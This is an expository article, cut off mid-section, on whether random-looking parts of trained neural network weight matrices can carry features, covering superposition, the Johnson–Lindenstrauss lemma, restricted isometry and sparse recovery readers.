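# Random projections as faithful information channels in neural network layers

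## Features, weight matrices and the question about random-looking weights

A random projection is a linear map that turns a list of n numbers into m numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the originals. Computer scientists use random projections to shorten long lists of data, because the short versions usually keep the distances between data points roughly intact. A neural network's weight matrices are also linear maps, and they normally start out as random numbers that training then adjusts. Parts of a trained matrix often still look random, which is a practical problem for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Those parts may be leftovers that an explanation can skip, or they may carry information from one layer to the next, in which case an explanation that skips them is wrong.

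### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network works through an input in layers. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are its activations, and a list of n activations is a vector: a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of n dimensions. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, adds a constant vector b (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry:

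y = σ(Wx + b)

Here n is the layer's input width, m is its output width, and the entries of y are the activations of its neurons. The usual textbook nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, two layers in a row would be equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix, so stacking layers would not let the network compute anything that a single layer couldn't.

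Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a running vector for each token that all layers share. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector representing the token itself, and each layer adds its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" by adding a vector, which stays there until a later layer subtracts it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that has the form above) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a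 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations: that the text is in French, say, or that the picture contains a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector h as a weighted sum. If the network represents M features, with values f₁ to f_M and directions w₁ to w_M, then

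h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M

where most of the values are zero on any given input. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, show the additivity with pictures. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both together. The activation vectors for the first two, added up, came close to the vector for the third. Photographs of a real dog and a real cat behaved the same way. The raw pixels did not, so the additivity comes from the network's processing.

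Researchers dispute how generally this holds. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that they have not agreed on the exact form of the hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, in which every feature has its own clean direction, almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. Arguments about random matrices and features apply only to whatever share of a network's features behaves linearly.

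A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more than m features by using directions that are nearly orthogonal, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced it in very small ReLU networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

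In a production model the numbers are much larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. Some 65% never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Dictionary entries are estimates of a network's features, and nobody has a confirmed list of the real ones. But these figures suggest that superposition would have to handle M in the millions and k, the number of features active at once, in the hundreds. An input with at most k active features is called k-sparse.

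The interference caused by superposition is easiest to see in a small case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three features in two dimensions, represented by unit vectors at 120° to each other. The reading for a feature is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. Two directions at 120° have inner product −1/2, so if only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and after the ReLU the right two features appear at half their strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

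The error that other active features cause in the reading of one feature is interference. For directions of length one, the reading of feature i is

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + (the sum of fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over all other features j)

and the bracket is the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call it positive when it inflates the reading and negative when it deflates it. A ReLU clears away the negative kind for features that are absent, as in the example. It does nothing for an active feature whose reading has come out too low.

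Sparsity makes it worthwhile for features to share dimensions. With the three directions at 120°, a single active feature disturbs the readings of the other two, but the ReLU removes that error completely. Errors survive only when several features are active at once, which is rare when features are sparse. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. Each feature is worth 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. A ReLU readout gets both right unless both are active, which happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². If one feature gets the whole dimension and the other is always read as absent, the error is p. Sharing therefore reduces the error fiftyfold at p = 1%, from 0.01 to 0.0002, but makes no difference at p = 50%.

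Higher-dimensional spaces can hold more nearly orthogonal directions than these examples suggest, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. This fact is closely tied to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma on distances under random maps. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies when a sparse vector can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries.

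### Singular values

Saying that "part of" a matrix looks random requires a way to divide the matrix into parts. The standard way is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of any shape into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a stretching factor called a singular value, and sends the result along one output direction. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

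The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), a stretch by 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, a stretch by 1. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1. (Each output direction equals its input direction here, which is not true of every matrix.) W is the sum of two pieces, one for each singular value. The piece for 3 has 1.5 in every entry, and the piece for 1 has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

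Dropping the pieces with the smallest singular values gives the closest approximation possible with the number of pieces that remain, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. In the example, the larger piece alone holds nine tenths of the sum of the squared entries of W, so it approximates W fairly well by that measure. But it sends the direction (1, −1) to zero, so if the network has put a feature along that direction, the approximation loses the feature completely.

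### Random starts and what training changes

If all neurons in a layer started with the same weights, they would all receive the same corrections and stay identical. Practitioners therefore usually draw each initial weight at random, often from a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero. In the standard mathematical model, which is what "random matrix" means when unqualified, the entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/m. This variance ensures that multiplying a vector by the matrix leaves its squared length unchanged on average.

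Training then adjusts each entry in many small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. A trained matrix is its random start plus the sum of these steps, and the total change is uneven. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks singular values during training in several kinds of network and finds that the largest ones grow disproportionately.

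Much of a network's random initialization can survive training. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, examined only the signs of the weights. In three pretrained networks, including a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the singular values of the sign matrices closely matched those of a matrix filled by coin flips. They also trained a transformer from scratch and measured the share of weights whose sign differed from its initial value. This share rose early in training and then typically stayed well below the one half expected from fresh coin flips, so most weights had their original signs. The magnitudes of the weights were much more orderly than the signs. These results don't settle whether the inherited signs do anything useful, but they show that a fully trained, working network can have a large random-looking component that comes directly from its initialization.

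### May an explanation ignore the part that looks random?

Suppose some part of a trained matrix looks just like its random start. May someone explaining the network ignore it?

A common way of modelling trained weights suggests that their random-looking part is noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) treats a trained matrix as signal plus random noise, and counts singular values inside the range expected of a random matrix as noise. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses a similar split to help choose which weights to delete, but calls it a modelling device and does not claim that trained networks are built that way.

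Some interpretability methods also set part of each matrix aside without testing whether it is random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break the matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, few of which matter on any one input. The method defines the remainder, Δ, as having no causal importance. Leaving Δ out raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, which suggests that this particular Δ matters little. But the fitting procedure penalized both the size of Δ and any effect of removing it, so the result is weak evidence about random-looking weights in general.

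Researchers at Anthropic have encountered a related problem in which overlapping features also make the connections between them overlap. Some of these connections are only side effects of the overlap, and are useless or even harmful to the network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that explaining a network as a whole may depend on whether these "interference weights" can be ignored, and they call for serious scrutiny of the claim that ignoring them is safe. Interference weights come from feature overlap rather than initialization, but they show that a weight's appearance can be very misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found that the largest direct connection from the token "IN" in a one-layer language model favours "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never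 occurs in the training data. They found both useful and harmful connections at every size.

Weights that look random may still carry information, because a random matrix is fixed once it is drawn. It maps a given feature to the same output direction every time, so later layers can learn during training to decode the feature from that direction.

In a thought experiment based on one by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, we insert a random square matrix R between a working network's word embeddings and the weights applied to them, then multiply those weights by the inverse of R. The network's outputs do not change. R would pass any fair test for randomness, yet setting it to zero would cut off everything the embeddings supply. We inserted the inverse by hand, but a real network would have to learn it. If R has fewer rows than columns, it has no inverse, so recovering its input has to rely on something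 else, such as sparsity.

The thought experiment answers less than the original question asks, because that question bundles together three separate ones.

Whether a random matrix can carry features is mostly a mathematical question. The answer depends on the widths n and m, how many features there are, how many are active, and which later part of the network or outside probe recovers them from the layer's output. There are also experimental hints, but they are hard to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on real models. Random layers may pass on structure that was already in the text, or the tests may be too easy.

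Mathematics cannot establish whether a trained network uses its random-looking weights in this way. A matrix may preserve every feature perfectly even if no later layer uses its output. A trained matrix has a learned part as well as a random part, and the learned part may already send the same features where they are needed.

Finding out what a network loses when the random-looking weights are removed takes an experiment, and the result needs careful interpretation. Removing the weights may not hurt performance even if they carry features, because another path through the residual stream may carry the same features. It may also hurt performance simply because the later layers were trained with the random part present, and its absence shifts all their inputs. The average loss can also hide damage. If a feature is active on one token in a million, a network could lose it entirely and the average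 would barely change.

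## How random matrices preserve distances and angles

Multiplying a set of vectors by a random matrix changes the distances between them slightly. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) bounds these changes. The bound depends on the output width m and the number of vectors, but not on the input width n.

### The lemma

Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with explicit constants. Take a distortion ε between 0 and 1, a number of points N, and an output width

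m ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Then for any N points in n-dimensional space there is a map f into m dimensions such that, for every pair of points u and v,

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

where ‖·‖ means length. The lemma only asserts that such a map exists, but the proof finds one by drawing it at random, without looking at the points. Dasgupta and Gupta project the points onto a random subspace and rescale them. Multiplying by a random matrix R, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/m, satisfies the same bound and is slightly easier to analyse.

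For a million points, 4 ln N is 55.3. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is 0.0833, so 664 dimensions are enough. At ε = 0.1 the denominator is 0.00467, and 11,842 dimensions are needed to meet the bound. The scikit-learn function *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* gives 663 and 11,841 because it rounds down. At ε = 0.01 it gives 1,112,658, which is useless because a million points always fit into 999,999 dimensions without distortion.

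We can also fix the width and solve for the distortion. At m = 4,096, a plausible width for a language model's residual stream, ε ≈ 0.175 for a million points. Since ε bounds the relative change in squared distances, the distances themselves change by at most about 9%. Squaring the number of points, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the width required for a given ε, whereas halving ε roughly quadruples it.

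### Why the lemma holds

Because R is linear, it maps u − v to Ru − Rv, and scaling u − v scales its image by the same factor. So it is enough to study how R changes the length of one fixed unit vector x.

Entry i of Rx is a sum of independent Gaussians, each multiplied by one entry of x. Such a sum is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance (x₁² + … + x_n²)/m = 1/m. Different entries of Rx use different rows of R, so they are independent. If we write entry i as gᵢ/√m, where gᵢ is a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), then

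‖Rx‖² = (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_m²)/m

The input width n has dropped out, so it does not appear in the lemma. The squared length is now an average of m independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/m), or 0.022 at m = 4,096. The distortion for a single pair of points is typically about 2%. The 17.5% guarantee is much weaker because it must hold for all half a trillion pairs.

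To cover them all, we need the probability of a rare, large deviation. If g is a standard Gaussian and s is less than 1/2, the average of exp(sg²) is 1/√(1 − 2s). Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applying it to exp(s(g₁² + … + g_m²)), with s positive, gives

P(‖Rx‖² ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ (1 − 2s)^(−m/2) · exp(−s(1 + ε)m)

The right-hand side is smallest at s = ε/(2(1 + ε)), where it equals exp(−(m/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))). Because ln(1 + ε) is at most ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3, the probability is at most

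exp(−(m/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3))

The same argument with negative s shows that ‖Rx‖² falls below 1 − ε with probability at most exp(−mε²/4), which is smaller still.

If m satisfies the lemma's condition, each of these probabilities is at most 1/N², so each pair fails with probability at most 2/N². By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 1 − 1/N. So a single draw of R preserves every pair with probability at least 1/N, which proves that a suitable map exists.

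For a million points, this bound guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance of success. Dasgupta and Gupta redraw the matrix until one works, but a network usually gets only one random start. Adding 2 ln(1/δ) to the numerator of the bound reduces the chance of failure to at most δ. For a million points at ε = 0.1, 99% confidence raises the required number of dimensions only from 11,842 to 13,816.

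The entries need not be Gaussian. Dasgupta and Gupta note that Dimitris Achlioptas obtained the same bound with suitably scaled entries of +1 and −1 chosen by coin flips. Allen-Zhu, Gelashvili and colleagues (2014), in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Compression with Neuroscience-Based Constraints*, tested such matrices on 1,000 random vectors with 3,000 entries each, for output widths from 10 to 1,280. Each fourfold increase in width roughly halved the distortion, as the theory predicts. They also show that without negative entries, the output width typically has to be at least half the input width, because the overlaps between columns are never negative and their errors add up instead of cancelling.

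### From distances to angles

A reader that takes inner products needs R to preserve angles as well as distances. Angles come almost free, because the squared lengths of two vectors and of their difference determine their inner product:

2⟨u, v⟩ = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²

If we include the origin among the N points, the lemma also covers lengths. Each term on the right then changes by at most a fraction ε of itself, so the inner product changes by at most (ε/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖u − v‖²). For two orthogonal unit vectors, this bound is 2ε. Larsen and Nelson (2016) use the same argument in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* and give the looser bound of 4ε.

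If the input to R is a list of M feature values, then n = M, and column i of R, rᵢ, is the direction to which R sends feature i. The output is a superposition with randomly chosen directions, and its interference comes from the overlaps ⟨rᵢ, rⱼ⟩. The same is true if the features start out as orthogonal directions in an ordinary activation vector. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that when a map preserves inner products, each entry of the input can be read to within ε times the input's length. With k features active at strength 1, that length is √k, so the permitted error grows in proportion to √k.

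For a million features at width 4,096, the actual overlaps are far smaller than the 2ε bound of 0.35 on each overlap, which alone would make superposition look unworkable.

### Typical overlap and worst overlap

The inner product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is typically about 1/√m in size. We can see this by rotating the space so that one vector is (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the inner product equal to the first entry of the other vector. That vector's m squared entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/m, and a typical entry is about 1/√m in size. At width m = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the two vectors about 1° from perpendicular.

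Among a million random directions, a few pairs are much closer than that. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) showed in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that, for N directions, m times the largest squared overlap is approximately 4 ln N − ln ln N, plus a random term whose size does not grow with N. The leading term alone gives a largest overlap of √(4 ln N/m) = 0.116 in our case. The smaller terms reduce it to about 0.11, seven times the typical value.

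A particular feature is unlikely to belong to the worst pair, so the forum post *how much superposition is there* calculates each direction's largest overlap with any other and averages it over all directions. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for a million directions at width 4,096. The post's own figures show that width matters much more than the number of features. By this measure, 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions overlap more than ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions.

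In *some costs of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Linda Linsefors used a worst-case overlap from a version of the lemma, √(8 ln M/m), as the typical overlap. For a million features at width 4,096 that is 0.164, about ten times too large. Errors from k active features add up like the steps of a random walk, so Linsefors multiplied the overlap by √k and concluded that a layer can have at most m/(8 ln M) features active at once. In our example the limit would be 37.

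A commenter pointed out that the typical overlap is 1/√m, which changes the limit to k < m. Linsefors agreed, explaining that the lemma gives something closer to the worst-case overlap, which the post had assumed was similar in size to the typical one. Another commenter had noticed a symptom of the same problem, which is that with 100 features in 100 dimensions, the original formula allows fewer than three to be active, even though each feature could have its own dimension.

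The correction matters at realistic scales. With k = 300, the rough upper figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, and m = 4,096, the typical interference is √(300/4,096) = 0.27 of a feature's strength. The original estimate gives 2.8, which would be large enough to hide every feature. But the corrected limit is too high for most purposes, because at k = m the noise in a single reading is as large as the signal. A reader that has to get a million features right at once will also encounter some errors about five times the typical size, so it can tolerate far fewer active features.

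### Could a designed matrix do better?

Training might give a network better directions than random ones. Two limits, one on overlaps and one on distances, show how much better they could be.

Larsen and Nelson quote a bound due to Lloyd Welch. Among M unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least (M/m − 1)/(M − 1). For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. The bound also holds for the average squared overlap, so choosing the vectors by design can remove the rare pairs with unusually large overlaps but can't noticeably reduce the typical overlap.

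*How much superposition is there* wrongly claims that even this is out of reach, and that placing directions cleverly gains essentially nothing at the sizes found in real networks. Larsen and Nelson (2014) point out in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* that Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes built from polynomials, beat random directions when the permitted overlap is small.

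For a width of 4,096, the construction splits the coordinates into 64 blocks of 64 and uses the finite field with 64 elements to label both the blocks and the positions within each block. Each polynomial p of degree at most 3 defines a vector whose entry in block a is 1/8 at position p(a) and zero everywhere else. The vector has length 1. There are 64⁴ such polynomials, or about 16.8 million. Two different polynomials agree for at most three values of a, so their vectors overlap by at most 3/64, or 0.047. The worst overlap among a million random directions is more than twice as large. The construction does not show whether a network could learn directions like these.

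Orthogonal features are an unusually easy case. Noga Alon proved that mapping M orthonormal vectors and the origin with distortion ε takes at least on the order of ln M/(ε² ln(1/ε)) dimensions, or M if that is smaller. This bound is lower than the dimension in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma by a factor of ln(1/ε), and Reed–Solomon codes can map these points into fewer dimensions than the lemma uses. In 2014, Larsen and Nelson constructed other sets of N points for which every linear map needs on the order of ln N/ε² dimensions, matching the lemma. In 2016, they extended the result to nonlinear maps for nearly the whole useful range of ε.

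The later proof is especially relevant here because its difficult points are sparse combinations of features. Let e₁ to e_M be orthonormal vectors, one per feature. For each set S of k = 1/(256ε²) features, let y_S be the sum of their vectors, rescaled to length 1. The inner product of y_S with eⱼ is 1/√k = 16ε if feature j is in S, and zero otherwise. A map that preserves distances changes these inner products by at most 4ε, so the features in S can still be identified from the images.

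Larsen and Nelson then count the bits needed to specify S, which is on the order of k ln(M/k). They show that, once the positions of the individual features are known, S can be recovered from a coarsely rounded m-dimensional image of y_S, which holds at most on the order of m bits. So m must be at least on the order of k ln(M/k), which is ln(ε²M)/ε² up to constants. This limit applies to any layer, trained or random, that preserves inner products this accurately.

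Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, determined the smallest width that works for every set of N points. Up to a constant factor, it is the smallest of n, N − 1 and ln(2 + ε²N)/ε². Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag had already proved that this is a lower bound for any map, and Jain proved that a linear map achieves it. Jain's map is tailored to the points, whereas a random matrix is chosen independently of them and needs a width with ln N in place of ln(2 + ε²N). For a million points at ε = 0.1, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so by this measure a network would gain little from replacing a random matrix with the best possible one.

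### A square matrix that crushes some directions

A square random matrix seems unable to preserve distances, because its singular values vary so widely. With n = m = 4,096, they run from almost 0 to about 2. Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin survey the largest and smallest singular values in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010). *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2013) cites their proof that the smallest is at most of order 1/√n when the entries have variance 1. With variance 1/n, the bound is of order 1/n, so this matrix shrinks one direction by a factor of several thousand. About 260 of its singular values, or 6%, are below 0.1.

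The answer is that a fixed vector almost never points mainly along the crushed directions. Let vᵢ be the input direction for singular value sᵢ. Then

‖Rx‖² = s₁²⟨x, v₁⟩² + s₂²⟨x, v₂⟩² + … + s_n²⟨x, v_n⟩²

For a unit vector x, the squared length of Rx is a weighted average of the squared singular values of R. If we choose x without regard to R, its weight is spread over all 4,096 directions, so the weak and strong directions balance and the average is close to 1.

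The proof of the lemma shows that the chance of the matrix shrinking a given vector to less than half its squared length is below 1 in 10¹⁷¹. At ε = 0.5, the lemma covers sets of up to about 10³⁷ points at this width. Although almost every matrix works for any given vector, it does not follow that almost every matrix works for all vectors at once. Anyone who has the matrix can compute its singular value decomposition and find a vector that it shrinks almost to zero.

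*A simple tool for bounding the deviation of random matrices on geometric sets* (2016) proves a more general theorem that covers both situations. The largest change in length over any set of vectors is at most a constant times the set's Gaussian complexity, divided by √m in our scaling. Gaussian complexity is the average, over draws of a standard Gaussian vector, of that vector's largest absolute inner product with any member of the set. For a million unit vectors it is at most about 5.4. For the ball of all vectors of length up to 1, it is of order √n (Vershynin, *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science*, 2016), which is about 64 here. Dividing by √m = 64 gives a tolerable error of 0.08 for the million vectors, but an error of 1 for the whole ball. That is as large as the longest vectors in the ball, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for all directions at once.

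### When features can respond to the matrix

The lemma requires us to choose the vectors independently of the matrix. But in a network, the random matrix is often there from the start, and training then shapes the features that pass through it.

If a layer computes Rx, backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the layer's output by Rᵀ, the transpose of R, to get the gradient that reaches x through that layer. The layers that produce x therefore adjust to R from the first training step, and after that we can no longer treat their features as independent of R.

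This dependence isn't necessarily harmful. Multiplying by Rᵀ scales the gradient along each input direction vᵢ by sᵢ, the same factor that R applies in the forward pass, so directions that R nearly destroys receive almost no gradient through it. This should tend to push useful features towards the directions that R transmits well. But it is only a heuristic, and in a transformer x also receives gradients through the residual stream that never pass through R. Hiding a feature from a particular layer may also reduce the loss, and training could do this by moving the feature into directions that R nearly destroys.

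The guarantee can fail when someone chooses inputs in response to earlier outputs. Computer scientists have studied this with an attacker who submits vectors to a system that receives only the compressed versions and has to estimate the original lengths. The attacker sees the estimates but never the matrix. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that a number of queries polynomial in m is enough to make any such system fail. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, reduced the number to m², up to logarithmic factors, and known defences can withstand about that many queries. If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, the same kind of matrix can handle exponentially many.

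In Cohen and Stemmer's attack, each query is a signal plus random noise. The attacker looks for correlations between the system's answers and the noise it added, and uses them to reshape the noise for the next round. Eventually, either the system has made many errors or the noise masks the signal after compression.

At m = 4,096, m² is about 17 million, fewer than the number of tokens in an ordinary language-model training run. Training also uses exact gradients, which are much more informative than estimated lengths. But the training objective doesn't reward defeating the matrix, and the attack needs an input more than 40 times as wide as the output, compared with four times in a typical MLP layer. The result shows that the independence condition matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that trained features violate it in a damaging way.

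We can check whether R preserves the lengths of feature directions in any particular network. If R still has its random initial values and the features are independent of it, then at width 4,096 R should map nearly every feature direction of length 1 to a vector whose squared length is within about 0.07 (three standard deviations) of 1. Squared lengths well above 1 would mean that the features have moved towards directions that R amplifies, and squared lengths well below 1 would mean that R is suppressing them.

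If the feature directions are fixed independently of the random matrix R, a wide enough R preserves the lengths of all their k-sparse combinations at once, even combinations chosen with full knowledge of R. Compressed sensing relies on this stronger guarantee to recover sparse signals.

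## Sparse features and what a later layer can read

A random matrix can preserve the length of every sparse combination of features without making the individual features easy to read. The number of features a later part of the network can recover depends on how it decodes them. A decoder that solves an optimization problem needs far fewer dimensions than one that takes a single inner product per feature, and a transformer's next layer starts with inner products.

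### What counts as a faithful channel

Let f be a list of M feature values between −1 and 1, at most k of them nonzero, and let T be the map from f to the layer's m outputs. A reader is a function g that turns those m numbers back into M estimates. Adapting the definition of recovery that Garg and colleagues use, we call T a faithful channel for the reader g, with error τ, over a set S of inputs, if

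|g(T(f))ᵢ − fᵢ| < τ for every feature i and every f in S

In a uniform guarantee, S is the set of all k-sparse inputs. In a typical-input guarantee, the input is drawn from a stated distribution, and the condition may fail with probability at most δ. The reader may depend on T, including any random matrix inside it, but must be fixed before the input arrives. If each feature is 0 or 1 and τ is at most 1/2, rounding the estimates gives the exact list of active features.

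The definition limits the largest error because a useless reader can have a lower total squared error than a useful one. Suppose that 50 of a million features are active, each at 1 or −1, in 4,096 dimensions. A reader that always outputs zero has a total squared error of 50. A reader that takes inner products with random feature directions has a total of about 12,200, because small errors on a million inactive features add up. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and equally variable, no linear reader can improve on the always-zero reader's error by more than a fraction m/M, which is 0.4% here. But the inner-product reader's typical error per feature is only 0.11, so a threshold at 1/2 would separate nearly all the active features from the inactive ones.

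Whether a map is faithful therefore depends on both the map and the reader. For the earlier pair of features that share one dimension, Shi and colleagues show that any linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU reader, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

### The restricted isometry property

Write the layer's output as y = Af, where column aᵢ of the m × M matrix A is the direction of feature i. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a condition on such matrices called the restricted isometry property. A has this property at order k, with distortion ε, if

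(1 − ε)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Af‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖f‖² for every k-sparse f

The condition covers infinitely many vectors, so the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma alone does not establish it. At order 2k, the condition also guarantees that the output determines any k-sparse input. If two different k-sparse lists gave the same output, their difference would be a nonzero 2k-sparse list that A sends to zero, which the condition rules out for any ε below 1.

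*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) derives the property from the same concentration inequality that proves the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Roughly, the argument starts with any k features, whose combinations form a k-dimensional subspace. In that subspace, 9^k points are enough to put one within 1/4 of every unit vector. If A changes the squared length of each of these points by at most ε/2, it changes the squared length of every unit vector in the subspace by at most ε. There are at most (eM/k)^k ways to choose the features, so the union bound has to cover at most (9eM/k)^k points. The chance of failure at any one point falls exponentially with the width m, so a width of order k log(M/k) is enough. The proof uses only the concentration inequality, which *Summary of 'A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry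 Property'* (Connell, 2017) states for all subgaussian entries, including Gaussians and coin flips.

This simple proof gives poor constants. For a million features and k = 50, we would need the property at order 100, which takes about 134,000 dimensions at a distortion of 0.41. Sharper proofs give much better constants. Checking whether a trained network's matrix has the property is NP-hard in general, so we can't simply test for it.

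### Reading by optimization

Basis pursuit is the standard nonlinear reader. Of all the lists f′ that would produce the observed output, it returns the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 3 is active, at strength 1, the output is (0.6, 0.8). Its inner products with the three directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so two inactive features look strongly active. The lists that fit this output have the form (0.6 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.8t, t). The sum of their absolute values is 1.4 at t = 0, falls to 1 at t = 1 and then rises again, so basis pursuit correctly returns (0, 0, 1). It can fail when two features are active. If the true list is (1, 1, 0), it returns (0.25, 0, 1.25), whose sum is 1.5 instead of 2.

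Recovery works with many more active features when the projection has more dimensions. The main theorem of compressed sensing is that a suitable matrix with on the order of k log(M/k) rows lets basis pursuit recover every k-sparse list of length M exactly, and a random matrix is suitable with high probability.

*Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) gives 2k ln(M/k) + 5k/4 as the best proven count for reconstructing a sparse vector. For k = 50 active features out of M = 1,000,000, that is 1,053 dimensions. This count applies to one list chosen independently of the matrix. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves that 11.7k(1.5 + ln(M/k)) Gaussian measurements are enough for all k-sparse lists at once, which comes to 6,672 for the same k and M. With 300 active features, even the count for a single list rises to 5,242. A layer of width 4,096 falls short of that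 but may still be wide enough, because the bound gives a sufficient width, which need not be the minimum.

*Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) shows that about 2k ln(M/k) noisy measurements are enough to approximately recover a single list.

One layer can't run basis pursuit, but several layers might approximate it. Common algorithms for this kind of problem repeatedly estimate the features, subtract their contribution from the activation vector and read what is left. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms of this kind.

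Vompa also tested such readers on real activations by building them into sparse autoencoders. On layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with an ordinary one-step autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.10. A version that found 32 features one after another, subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by 0.04. A different iterative method, run for 8 or 16 steps, did slightly worse than the one-step version. So a nonlinear reader can sometimes extract more than a single linear step, but these results don't show that the model itself reads its activations that way.

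### Reading with one inner product

A linear probe for feature i is a vector bᵢ, and its reading is the inner product ⟨bᵢ, y⟩. Each row of the next layer's weight matrix is such a probe. The simplest choice is the matched probe, bᵢ = aᵢ, which gives the readings used so far. In general, the interference from feature j is fⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

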